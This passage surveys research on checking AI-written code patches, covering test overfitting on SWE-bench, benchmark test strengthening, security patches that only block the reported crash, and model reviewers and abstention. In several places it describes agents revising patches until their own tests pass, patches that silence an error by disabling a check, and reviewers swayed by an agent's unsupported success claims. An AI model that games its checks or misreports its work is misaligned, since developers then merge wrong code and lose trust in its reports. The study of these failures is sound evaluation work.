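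Even weak tests can rank patches well if there are enough of them and their errors are independent. Suppose each test passes 25% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones. With a single test and random tie-breaking, a correct patch beats a wrong one about 60% of the time, because most comparisons end in a tie. With 20 such tests, it wins about 97% of the time. If all 20 tests err on the same patches, it still wins only about 60% of the time.

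The Google results come from a small set of bugs, and the selection figures probably cover only those for which Passerine wrote at least one correct patch, since recall is undefined otherwise. For 57% of the 80 bugs, BRT Agent wrote failing tests, but none were valid. On those bugs, a correct patch may score zero, and a wrong patch that passes a faulty test can rank first.

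## Wrong patches that pass every check

A patch can pass every test a system runs and still be wrong. The most direct measurement of this in issue repair comes from *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2026), by Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, the team that built e-Otter++. They ran the one patch that Agentless submits for each of 449 issues against the one test that e-Otter++ selects for that issue, then judged the patches by the hidden tests and the benchmark's regression tests.

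With Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing both the patches and the tests, 229 patches passed, and 50 of those (21.8%) were wrong. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) were wrong. For Claude, the accepts and rejects look roughly like this:

| | Passes the generated test | Fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 179 | about 50 | about 229 |
| Wrong patches | 50 | about 170 | about 220 |
| Total | 229 | 220 | 449 |

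The split of the failing patches is an estimate based on the paper's total of 229 issues solved by Agentless with Claude. Other counts in the paper don't quite fit that total, but it is close to the 228 that Agentless would solve at its rate in the TestPrune experiments, where it solved 254 of the 500 Verified issues with the same model.

On these numbers, the test raised the share of correct patches from about 51% to 78% and discarded about one in five correct patches. This gain is useful, especially since the patches had already passed Agentless's own filter. But the second check was not independent of the first, because the same model wrote the patches and the tests, and e-Otter++ uses Agentless patches to choose among its tests.

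The tests also ran less of the changed code when they accepted a wrong patch. The median test ran every changed line for correct patches, but under 80% for wrong ones. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using low coverage as a warning sign. The averages are much closer, at 95% for correct patches and 90% for wrong ones, so a strict coverage threshold would probably discard many correct patches.

### Revising a patch until it passes

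Many repair systems let the model revise a patch that fails a test, which can fit the patch too closely to that test. One of the 449 issues concerns Django's admin site, the pages on which staff manage a website's data. It showed read-only JSON values in Python's notation, as `{'foo': 'bar'}` instead of `{"foo": "bar"}`. The generated test checked exactly this example. The first patch failed it, and the model revised the patch to the following:

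```python
elif isinstance(field, JSONField):
    try:
        return json.dumps(value)
    except (TypeError, ValueError):
        return empty_value_display
```

This version passes the generated test but fails the developers' hidden test, which includes a dictionary whose key is the pair `('a', 'b')`. JSON doesn't allow such keys, so `json.dumps` raises an error and the patch displays the placeholder for an empty field. The hidden test expects the value in Python's notation. The quoted issue doesn't specify what to show in this case, but hiding existing data is hard to defend.

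Ahmed and colleagues tried this kind of revision on all 220 issues where Claude's patch had failed its test. An LLM critic read the error logs and decided whether the patch or the test was at fault, and the model rewrote that one, up to 15 times. This led to 22 more patches passing, but 14 of them were wrong. Including these 22 raised the share of wrong patches among all accepted patches from 21.8% to 25.5%. With GPT-4o, 13 of the 22 newly accepted patches were wrong, and the share rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

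The eight correct patches gave Claude a net gain of only five solved issues, because one had already been correct before the revision and the loop also turned two other correct patches into wrong ones. The model changed only the code in 18 of the 22 cases and only the test in three.

The error rate is high partly because of which issues entered the loop. By the estimate above, fewer than a quarter of those 220 patches were correct initially, so 8 correct out of 22 is still better than the group as a whole. Passing after revision is evidence of a fix, but much weaker evidence than passing on the first attempt.

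Hiding the test from Claude didn't clearly help. When Claude learned only whether its patch had passed, 18 patches passed after revision, and 13 of those were wrong. When Claude didn't get the critic's hints either, 14 passed, and 8 of those were wrong. These groups are too small to show which setting is better.

As a limit case, the researchers put the hidden tests into the loop. Even then, 5.8% of the Claude patches and 11.3% of the GPT-4o patches that passed the revealed tests broke a regression test. By the paper's count, Claude solved only 14 more issues than before. For most of the remaining issues, the model evidently couldn't write the fix. Stronger models would probably gain more from good tests.

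### Comparing patches with the developers' fix

All these figures count a patch as correct if it passes the hidden tests. Those tests are stronger than a pipeline's filter, because developers wrote them knowing what the fix should do, but wrong patches can pass them too. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that had passed the checks of SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from three leading tools of the time, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

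They first ran all of each project's test files, whereas the benchmark runs only those that the developers edited. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the reference patch passes. In one Django task, for example, CodeStory had to write session data in an older format. Its patch passed the edited test files but failed another test because Django's existing function for reading that format couldn't read the result.

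To find errors that no existing test catches, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which looks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with another. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the project's tests on both patched versions and records which functions lead to the changed code. It picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those with the fewest calls between them and the change.
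2. It gives GPT-4o mini both patches, the relevant code and examples of how the tests reach it. The model reasons about how the patches differ and writes ten test files for each chosen function.
3. If a test fails with both patches, the model sees the results and tries to repair it, at most twice.
4. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

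PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. Running all the developers' tests would have missed more than four-fifths of these.

One of them concerns SymPy, the mathematics library. SymPy normally simplifies expressions as it creates them, but users can turn this off. With simplification off, creating the point (1, 2) failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted." CodeStory and the developers changed the same check in different ways.

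The check uses `im`, which extracts the imaginary part of a number. With simplification off, `im` returns something that Python counts as true even for a real number, so the old check rejected every point. The developers added `.is_zero is False` after the call to `im`, so the new check rejects a point only if the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. CodeStory instead put the whole check under the condition `if evaluate:`, which skips it when simplification is off. Both patches fix the reported example and pass the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff's test tries to create a point with the imaginary coordinate `I`. The developers' patch correctly raises an error, while CodeStory's patch creates the invalid point.

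Different behaviour need not be an error, however. The researchers inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently, and could reach a firm verdict on only a third:

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Certainly correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Uncertain, because the issue doesn't specify the behaviour | 51 | 66.2% |

Based on this sample, an estimated 11.0% of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified are wrong, counting every uncertain patch as correct. The share would be about 31% if all the uncertain patches were wrong.

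PatchDiff compares a candidate with the reference patch, so a repair system can't use it as is on a new issue. But its results suggest that experiments that judge patches by hidden tests undercount false accepts. If 11% of the 179 Claude patches counted as correct in the Agentless experiment were wrong, about 30% of the accepted patches would be wrong, not 21.8%. This is only a rough estimate, because the patches came from different tools.

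### Strengthening the benchmarks' tests

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to add the missing tests to the benchmarks in *UTBoost*. They had GPT-4o write extra tests from the issue and the developers' own tests. Whenever a candidate and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had been too weak. They found 36 tasks with tests that were too weak. Among the patches that had passed the original tests for these tasks, 92 of 584 (15.7%) were wrong in Verified and 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong in Lite.

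Some wrong patches passed because SWE-bench reads test results from a text log, and its parser mishandled test names that spanned two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. A corrected parser exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified that had counted as passing. A repair pipeline that misreads test logs could accept wrong patches in the same way.

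In a much larger effort that followed in March 2026, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages. The model first wrote tests using the reference patch, made the over-specific ones more general, and added tests for relevant lines that no test had run. It then wrote mutants, which are altered versions of the reference patch that still pass the original tests but are meant to contain a subtle error. Three LLMs voted on whether each mutant was wrong. If a wrong mutant passed the strengthened tests, the model wrote a test to catch it, and if a harmless one failed, the model relaxed the test responsible.

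The researchers applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best systems on the public leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. On a sample of 150 tasks from the harder SWE-Bench Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, so difficult tasks don't necessarily have better tests.

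Most of the improvement after the initial tests came from the mutants. The initial tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Targeting lines that no test had run raised this to 198, and adding the mutants raised it to 251. A test can evidently run the faulty line and still miss the fault if it doesn't check the right result, which is another reason to be wary of coverage as a measure of a filter's strength.

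Even these tests were too strict for 53 tasks, where they required details specific to the reference patch. The system had written them with access to that patch and a step for removing over-specific tests. The SWE-ABS team found the faulty tests by inspecting all 500 tasks and corrected them by hand. With those 53 tasks excluded, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, about 15%. A repair pipeline that added harder tests to catch more wrong patches would face the same problem, but without a reference patch to check the tests on.

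The 19.8% is well above the 11.0% from the PatchDiff study. The systems and tests differ, but the treatment of vague issues may also contribute to the gap. Wang and colleagues left most of the divergent patches undecided, whereas every patch must either pass or fail a strengthened test. Some of the rejected patches may be based on a reasonable interpretation of a point that the issue left open.

Judging patches by reading them is also unreliable. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) compared 251 passing patches by SWE-agent and GPT-4 with the developers' fixes and attributed 31% of the passes to weak tests. One patch they call incorrect changes a Django set that stores its items as dictionary keys. They object that the patch reverses only the keys, while the developers' fix reverses the whole dictionary. But iterating over a reversed dictionary in Python also gives only its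 keys, so the two patches seem to do the same thing.

OpenAI's audits also found weak tests, though these were not the main complaint. In SWE-bench Verified, its reviewers mostly found tests that were too strict. Of the 138 tasks they reviewed, 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details, and 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description didn't mention. But they reviewed only tasks that o3 often failed, which are less likely to have weak tests. In SWE-Bench Pro, weak tests were the fault that OpenAI's human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in its agent-assisted review. Both reviews covered only tasks flagged by an automated screen, so they could have missed other tasks with weak tests.

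### Why wrong patches pass

Wrong patches most often pass because no test tries the input on which they fail. SWE-ABS examined 100 of the patches that its tests had rejected. It attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others, and only 14 to a wrong data type or a mistake at the boundary of a range.

Twenty-five patches for the same Django issue pass the original test but fail when the database password isn't text. The issue asks Django to give the password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The reference patch converts the password with `str()`, but these patches don't. They pass the test because its password, `'secret'`, is already text. A website whose password setting is the number 12345 would get an error.

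An issue for the charting library seaborn involves a curve-fitting function that must handle missing values. The developers' test has missing values in both `x` and `y`. IBM's SWE-1.0 system wrote a patch that removes missing values from each list separately and raises an error if the lists then differ in length. The patch passes the test but fails when only `x` has a missing value. It also looks unsafe when the lengths match. If the first value of `x` and the last value of `y` are missing, the patch would pair the remaining values wrongly without raising an error.

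A test can also miss a branch of the new code. One CodeStory patch for SymPy catches `SympifyError` without defining or importing it. None of the benchmark's tests run that branch, so the mistake goes unnoticed.

Other patches fix the reported bug but change something else. Of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged certainly wrong, eight were wrong because they made changes that the reference patch did not. In one Django task, LearnByInteract correctly made the code remove a dictionary entry only if it exists, but also repeated the line that adds an item to a list, so each item appeared twice.

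A pipeline has an advantage over the benchmark because it can run all the existing tests, which would have caught 11 of those 22 wrong patches. A pipeline that runs only a handful of regression tests to save time loses part of this advantage unless it chooses them well.

Existing tests help less when the patch and the generated test misread the issue in the same way. One issue for the plotting library Matplotlib is about an error when saving a figure with pickle, Python's format for storing objects. The error comes from the canvas, the object that draws the figure. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas on saving and leaves it empty after loading, whereas the reference patch keeps it accessible. Wang and colleagues counted CodeStory's patch as uncertain because the issue doesn't specify which behaviour the user needs.

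A test generated on the assumption that the canvas is disposable would probably save and reload a figure and check only that no error occurs, so CodeStory's patch would pass. How often this happens is unknown. Ahmed and colleagues did not separate faulty patches from faulty tests among their 50 false accepts, because that would have required reading every case closely.

The SymPy patch illustrates a fourth problem, in which a patch suppresses the symptom without fixing the cause. The report was about an error message, and CodeStory's patch stopped the message by disabling the check that produced it. A test that only confirms the absence of an error would pass with either this patch or a real fix.

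### Security patches that only stop the crash

Patches that only suppress symptoms are a particular danger in vulnerability repair. *PatchBench* (2026) points out that if validation replays only the reported crashing input, a guard that blocks this one input passes just as a robust fix would.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how often such patches pass. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, and had three Claude models write patches. They built each patched program, ran the crashing input ten times and ran the project's regression tests. They then added the test the developers had written for their own fix.

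| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the regression tests | Passes the developers' new test | Crash-stopping patches that fail the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The strongest model's patches stopped nine crashes in ten, but a third of the patches that did so failed the developers' new test. Nearly every patch passed the regression tests, so those tests did little to catch the wrong ones. Regression tests often don't run the code around the vulnerability.

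One case involves PHP's `range()` function, which produces a list of values between two limits. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP treated both arguments as text, although neither was. The developers corrected the condition for treating arguments as text. Le and colleagues compare this fix with a more defensive patch that raises an error if either argument isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the old tests. But the defensive patch also rejects calls such as `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the `'0'` to a number. The developers' fix preserves this behavior.

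A generated test might not have caught the mistake. A model that treated mixed arguments as illegal could write a test that requires an error for `range(9.9, '0')`. Such a test would be toxic, because the defensive patch would pass it and the developers' fix would fail.

This example also shows that a patch can fail the developers' test and still remove the vulnerability. The 32.7% therefore measures disagreement with the developers' intended behaviour, and the share of programs still open to attack could be considerably lower. A maintainer would have reason to reject a patch whether it leaves the vulnerability in place or only departs from the intended behaviour.

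Smaller manual checks gave similar results. In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025), researchers read 31 GPT-4o patches that stopped crashes in the Linux kernel. They judged 10 plausibly correct, 14 wrong, and 7 helpful, meaning that the patch changed the right functions but didn't fix the root cause. However, they judged patches by how similar they were to the developers' fix, so they could have counted a sound but unusual solution as wrong.

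Validation is better when it uses more inputs, both crashing and harmless. *PatchBench* runs a patched program on several crashing inputs, and also on a large set of harmless ones to check that it still produces the expected results. A repair system could do some of this itself by using a fuzzer to produce variations of a crashing input. Finding the right output for a harmless input is harder when the bug also affected the unpatched program's output.

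Security patches written by people can also be defective. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites research that found about 12% of security patches defective, with 7% failing to fix the vulnerability fully and 5% introducing a new one. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) describes an incomplete fix in PyYAML, a library for reading configuration files, that still let attackers run their own code and required a second fix. Patches written by a model deserve at least as much suspicion, and blocking the reported exploit once should not be enough to accept one.

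### Patches that maintainers would not merge

Maintainers want more from a patch than correct behaviour. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them. (PRs are pull requests.) The patches in the main analysis had all passed SWE-bench's tests and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

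The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests.

The reviewers rejected patches for three main reasons: they didn't properly resolve the issue, they broke other code, or their code was of poor quality. Patches with either of the first two faults are false accepts, and better tests might have caught them. Tests of behaviour can't catch poor quality, because a patch may duplicate an existing function or ignore the project's conventions and still behave correctly. METR found little change between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 in the share of patches that maintainers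 would merge. Many more of Opus 4's patches passed the tests, but maintainers rejected the additional ones for quality alone.

The experiment was harder for the models than ordinary work because they had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. The experiment was also easier in one way, because the maintainers ignored missing tests, though they would normally require them. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so current models may do better.

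Ordinary tests also rarely check speed. In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared patches from newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6, on 262 tasks that each had at least two different passing patches, counting the reference patch. They ran the test for the fix repeatedly and found a statistically significant difference in the number of processor instructions the patches executed on 42% of the tasks.

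On average, each model's patches ran within about 3% of the reference patch's speed. But in one case, three ways of fixing the bug all passed the tests, even though two of them brought back a large dependency that the developers had deliberately removed, and running time varied by more than a factor of two. Peng and colleagues measured speed with the benchmark's existing tests, so a pipeline with a valid reproduction test could do the same with little extra work.

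A slow patch can even be a security problem. Some regular expressions take an extremely long time on specially chosen text, which an attacker can submit to make a website stop responding. *VulnRepairEval* lists a 2024 Django vulnerability of this kind that arose from an incomplete fix for earlier ones. A test that tries a few short, ordinary strings would finish almost instantly with or without the flaw.

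## Adding a model reviewer and the option to submit nothing

Several patches often pass the same tests, and one faulty test can put a wrong patch ahead of a correct one. Many systems therefore add a reviewer, a language model that reads the issue and the patch and scores the patch without running it. For the username bug, a reviewer may detect that a patch changes only one of the two validators that contain the faulty pattern. But if every patch is wrong, the reviewer will still rank one of them first, so some designers also let the system submit nothing.

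### How R2E-Gym combines tests with a reviewer

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated tests and a reviewer separately and then together. The team trained three models from the open Qwen2.5-Coder family: one to fix bugs, one to write tests and one to review. The bug-fixing model made 26 attempts at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

The testing agent looks at the project's existing tests, then writes a script of ten new tests that cover different inputs and edge cases. The system also runs the regression tests. A patch's test score is the number of generated tests it passes, or 0 if another candidate does better on the regression tests.

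The reviewer reads the issue, the patch and the log of the repair agent's work, which contains its commands, their output and its comments along the way. Jain and colleagues trained the reviewer on 5,700 logs, half of them from successful attempts, to answer YES or NO. Its score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers:

reviewer score = *P*(YES) / (*P*(YES) + *P*(NO))

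The system keeps the *n* patches with the highest reviewer scores and adds the two scores:

final score = test score + reviewer score, for the top *n* patches
final score = −∞, for all others

In practice, the regression check comes after the top-*n* step, so that at least one of the remaining patches keeps its test score. The test score is a whole number and the reviewer score lies between 0 and 1, so a high reviewer score can't make up for even one failed test. The reviewer therefore affects the choice only by removing patches and by breaking ties. Suppose that four patches for the username bug all pass the regression tests, that the generated tests ignore the Unicode validator, and that one of them demands an invented error message:

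| Patch | Correct? | Tests passed | Reviewer score | Final score with *n* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixes both validators | Yes | 6 | 0.90 | 6.90 |
| B: fixes only the ASCII one | No | 6 | 0.70 | 6.70 |
| C: only adds a comment | No | 2 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| D: like B, but with the invented message | No | 7 | 0.20 | −∞ |

D would win on tests alone, and also on a plain sum of the two scores. The top-*n* step removes D, and the reviewer score then ranks A above B.

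| Selection method | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Reviewer only | 42.8% |
| Tests only | 43.7% |
| Reviewer and regression tests, no generated tests | 47.4% |
| Reviewer and tests, with Agentless's generated tests | 48.8% |
| Reviewer and tests, without the top-*n* step | 49.8% |
| Reviewer and tests, full method | 51.0% |
| Perfect selection | 64.4% |

Perfect selection would have added 30 percentage points to the single-attempt result. Tests alone achieved about a third of that gain, and the full method achieved just over half. Tests and the model reviewer evidently make different mistakes, since either one alone levelled off at about 43% however many candidates it had. The top-*n* step accounts for only six of the 500 issues, which could be luck.

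Extra test runs also helped more than extra repair attempts, and they usually take less computing time. Going from 16 to 21 repair attempts raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the testing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%.

### Why generated tests leave so many ties

To see why the gains from tests alone level off, Jain and colleagues measured how often a test separates correct patches from wrong ones. They call a test distinguishing if the best result among the correct patches differs from the best result among the wrong ones. For example, a test that a correct patch passes is distinguishing only if every wrong patch fails it.

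For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests were distinguishing. This measure is strict in that it excludes a test that catches nine wrong patches out of ten, but generous in that it includes toxic tests. Many of the other tests passed on the unfixed code or failed on the reference patch, mostly because of bugs in the tests.

Toxic tests were rare overall, but for a few issues they made up as much as 10% of the tests, or one in a script of ten. If the other nine give a correct patch and a wrong patch the same results, the choice between the patches depends on the toxic test.

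### What a reviewer relies on

The R2E-Gym reviewer depends heavily on the agent's log. When Jain and colleagues trained a version that saw only the issue and the patch, the share of issues solved fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, although the patch alone determines whether the fix is correct. In the log for a wrong SymPy patch, they found that the two passages that most influenced a YES were the agent's own claims of success, such as "Ensured edge cases are handled" and "Great! The fix works."

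An agent can write such sentences about a bad patch as easily as about a good one. But the log also contains commands and test output, which are legitimate evidence. Another version, apparently trained on logs without the agent's comments, still solved 41.4%, so the comments probably explain only a small part of the difference.

*SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024), a repair system, has a model write a reproduction test and runs it before and after the patch. The reviewer then reads the issue, the patch, the test and both results, rather than the agent's account of those results. It judges the patch and the test separately, and its prompt warns that either may be wrong.

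In one SymPy issue, the generated test compared an object with a piece of text, so it would have failed for any patch. The reviewer rejected the test and approved the patch, which was correct. A filter based on the test alone would have discarded the patch.

Ruan and colleagues checked these judgments on 119 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, counting a patch as accepted only if the reviewer approved both the patch and the test. The reviewer accepted 26 of the 42 correct patches (a recall of 61.9%) and 26 of the 77 wrong ones, so precision was 50.0%, up from 35% without the reviewer. Under this rule, the correct SymPy patch would count as a false reject because the reviewer rejected its test.

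### Newer reviewers and checklists

Reviewers have improved with more training data and longer inputs. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained one that can read logs of up to 256,000 tokens (short pieces of text). With the older limit of 32,000, only about one log in eight fitted. They compared it with test-based selection on SWE-bench Verified, using 32 attempts per issue by two Qwen models:

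| Selection method | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless's tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE's tests, an extension of R2E-Gym's | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-RM's reviewer | 62.0% | 74.6% |

With the stronger model, selecting patches using Agentless's tests did slightly worse than no selection. This fits the earlier point that faulty tests can turn more correct choices into wrong ones when most candidates are good. The comparison doesn't include tests combined with the SWE-RM reviewer, so it doesn't show whether adding tests would improve on the reviewer alone.

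Shum and colleagues also measured calibration, which matters for a system that can decline to submit. If a reviewer is well calibrated, about 90% of the patches it scores at 0.9 are correct. A system needs this to accept patches using a fixed threshold, though not to rank them. On the stronger model's attempts, SWE-RM's scores were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 28 for an older reviewer.

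A trained reviewer can also do worse than random choice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, tested several reviewers on 148 Verified issues for which eight attempts by two Claude models included both successes and failures. A random choice was correct 57.9% of the time. A reviewer trained only on logs from benchmark tasks, about 4,200 of them, was correct 45.6% of the time. Shum and colleagues likewise found that reviewers trained on fewer than 5,000 logs could get worse as the number of candidates grew. With more candidates, a wrong one is more likely to get a high score.

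The best reviewer in the same study reached 73.8%. Its training data included about 150,000 pieces of work from real users' sessions. Only about 4% of these had a record of how much of the agent's code survived in the merged version, so the reviewer also learned to predict 24 labelled features of each session, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. When it chose among four attempts by the same model, it beat chance by only 3.9 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from recognising which model made the attempt.

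Another approach is to have a model write a checklist for the issue before judging any patches. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to explore the repository and write roughly 20 criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marked each criterion as met or not, and the patch's score was the weighted share of criteria it met. GPT-5 received only the issue, the checklist and the patch, so the repair agent's comments could not influence its marking.

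With 16 Qwen3-Coder attempts per issue, selecting patches with the checklists solved 54.2% of Verified issues, compared with 49.0% using tests written by the same Claude model and 50.2% using a direct GPT-5 verdict on each patch. The checklists cost about 29 cents per issue, against 52 cents for tests. But Claude and GPT-5 are both much stronger than Qwen3-Coder, so a developer with access to them would probably do better to have them write the patch. It isn't clear how much a checklist helps when the same model both writes and reviews the patch.

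Checklists, like tests, can be too strict. One criterion required a patch to add a method with a particular name to a particular class, which would penalize a sound fix made elsewhere. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5 to review cases where a patch passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 classified 54% of the objections as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were redundant, over-specific or mistaken.

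*R2E-Gym*'s reviewer is no longer competitive. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a reviewer scores a random successful attempt above a random failed one, where guessing gives 50%. R2E-Gym's reviewer scored 64% on Verified and 55% on a benchmark covering other languages. GPT-5.4, without special training, scored 76% and 60%. Zeng and colleagues' own reviewer, which searches the repository for evidence and reads the developers' reference patch, scored 81% and 72%. Even with that patch to compare against, it ranked about one pair in five wrongly on Verified. Because it needs the reference patch, it can help train a repair model but can't select patches for a new bug.

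### Declining bugs and withholding patches

Google's researchers have studied what happens when a repair system may stay silent. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Abstain and Validate*, added two filters to Passerine, the company's repair agent. One declines bugs that the agent is unlikely to fix (abstention), and the other withholds patches that are unlikely to be correct (validation). The process has four steps:

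1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the bug's title and description and predicts whether a repair attempt will succeed. If the probability it assigns to "success" is below 0.5, the system declines the bug.
2. Passerine attempts the remaining bugs. The system discards patches that don't build or that break tests directly connected to the edited files. It also discards any attempt in which the agent's last test run failed.
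3. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a description of what a correct fix should do. It sees the bug report and the original versions of the files that the patch edits, but not the patch.
4. A second call to the model compares the patch with this description, the report and the test results. It returns a verdict, an explanation and a confidence score.

The system can show every patch with a positive verdict, or only those with confidence scores in the top quarter or top tenth.

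Adding five guidelines to the prompt, such as whether the report states the problem clearly and points to the faulty code, improved the prediction in step 1. The success rate on the accepted bugs was 21% with the guidelines and 17% without them. The accepted reports were also longer and named more pieces of code.

Cambronero and colleagues also tried a reviewer that read the agent's entire log instead of the written description in step 3. Among patches that had passed the build and regression checks, it accepted all the correct ones but also 93% of the wrong ones. Given the description instead, the reviewer accepted 76% of the correct patches and 42% of the wrong ones. This is consistent with the R2E-Gym finding that an agent's account of its own work can mislead a reviewer, although the missing description could also explain the difference.

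Like a generated test, a description can contain the same mistake as the patch. One report was a request to show a number without decimals when users choose to "burn" points. The description named the right function but didn't limit the change to that case. The agent's patch removed the decimals everywhere, and the reviewer accepted it.

Cambronero and colleagues tested the filters on 174 bugs that Google employees had reported, with 20 repair attempts for each. A patch counted as successful if it passed the developers' hidden test. The baseline success rate was 11% with no filter, or 14% with only the build and regression checks. Among the patches shown, abstention raised the success rate by up to 13 percentage points, validation by up to 15, and the two together by up to 39.

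Abstention surprisingly adds to validation, even though both use the bug report. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch biases a model toward accepting it, whereas a prediction made beforehand reflects the quality of the report.

### What is lost when the system stays silent

The system can have a higher success rate among the patches it shows without fixing more bugs. The table below gives estimated results if the system showed one randomly chosen surviving patch for each bug. The last two columns come from multiplying the published rates by the number of bugs.

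| Filter | Bugs left | Success rate | Expected successes | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 | 154 |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% | 8 | 31 |
| Abstention, positive verdicts | 33 | 29% | 10 | 23 |
| Abstention, top quarter | 25 | 35% | 9 | 16 |
| Abstention, top tenth | 12 | 53% | 6 | 6 |

The strictest setting eliminated about 96% of the failures but also more than two-thirds of the successes. Abstention, the first step, removed most of the successes. Passerine had fixed about 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts, and only about 17 of those remained. Validation then recovered a little, because it removed wrong attempts at bugs that also had correct ones.

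Validation also rejects some good patches. If Passerine produced one successful patch for a bug, the system would show it 54% of the time when it accepted every positive verdict, but only 16% of the time when it accepted the top tenth.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a wrong patch costs. Let *v* be the value of a correct patch to a developer and *c* the cost of reading and rejecting a wrong one. Showing a patch that is correct with probability *p* pays off on average if *pv* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means that

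*p* > *c* / (*v* + *c*)

On SWE-bench, *c* is zero because a wrong patch and a missing patch both score nothing. Submitting any patch that might be right is therefore better than abstaining. By this standard, the unfiltered system is the best in the table, with 20 successes.

In a product, wrong patches take up developers' time, and too many may lead developers to ignore the tool. If rejecting a wrong patch takes a tenth of the time that a correct one saves, the unfiltered system saves, on balance, about as much time as 4 correct patches, while abstention with positive verdicts saves about as much as 7. If rejecting a wrong patch takes half the time that a correct one saves, the unfiltered system wastes far more time than it saves, and the strictest setting is the best of the five. These estimates slightly overstate the time wasted by the unfiltered system, because some of its failures produced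 no patch to read.

A reviewer also adds less when the system already has a reliable test. Cambronero and colleagues tried validation on 50 bugs found by sanitizers, each with a working reproduction test. Half of the patches that passed this test were correct, and showing only the top tenth by confidence raised the share to 62%. For data races, in which parts of a program interfere by using the same memory at once, validation did no better than the test alone. Without any reviewer, a developer willing to read four patches that had passed the test would have found a correct one for 74% of the bugs.

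## Tests written by the repair agent itself

In Agentless, the model writes patches and tests separately, and the filter runs the tests on the patches only at the end. Most current systems are agents, which can write a test, run it, edit the code and run the test again before submitting a patch. A test used this way is no longer a separate check on the patch, because the model sees the test while it writes the fix, can change either of them to make the test pass, and decides when to stop.

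Suppose an agent correctly fixes the username bug, but its test still fails because it expects an invented error message. The agent may realise that the test is wrong and correct it, which a separate filter can't do. But it could also make the test pass by adding the invented message to Django.

### How often agents write tests

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs of mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. The agent works through a command line, and its standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but leaves the details to the model. With this prompt, six models behaved very differently:

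| Model | Issues for which it wrote a test file | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
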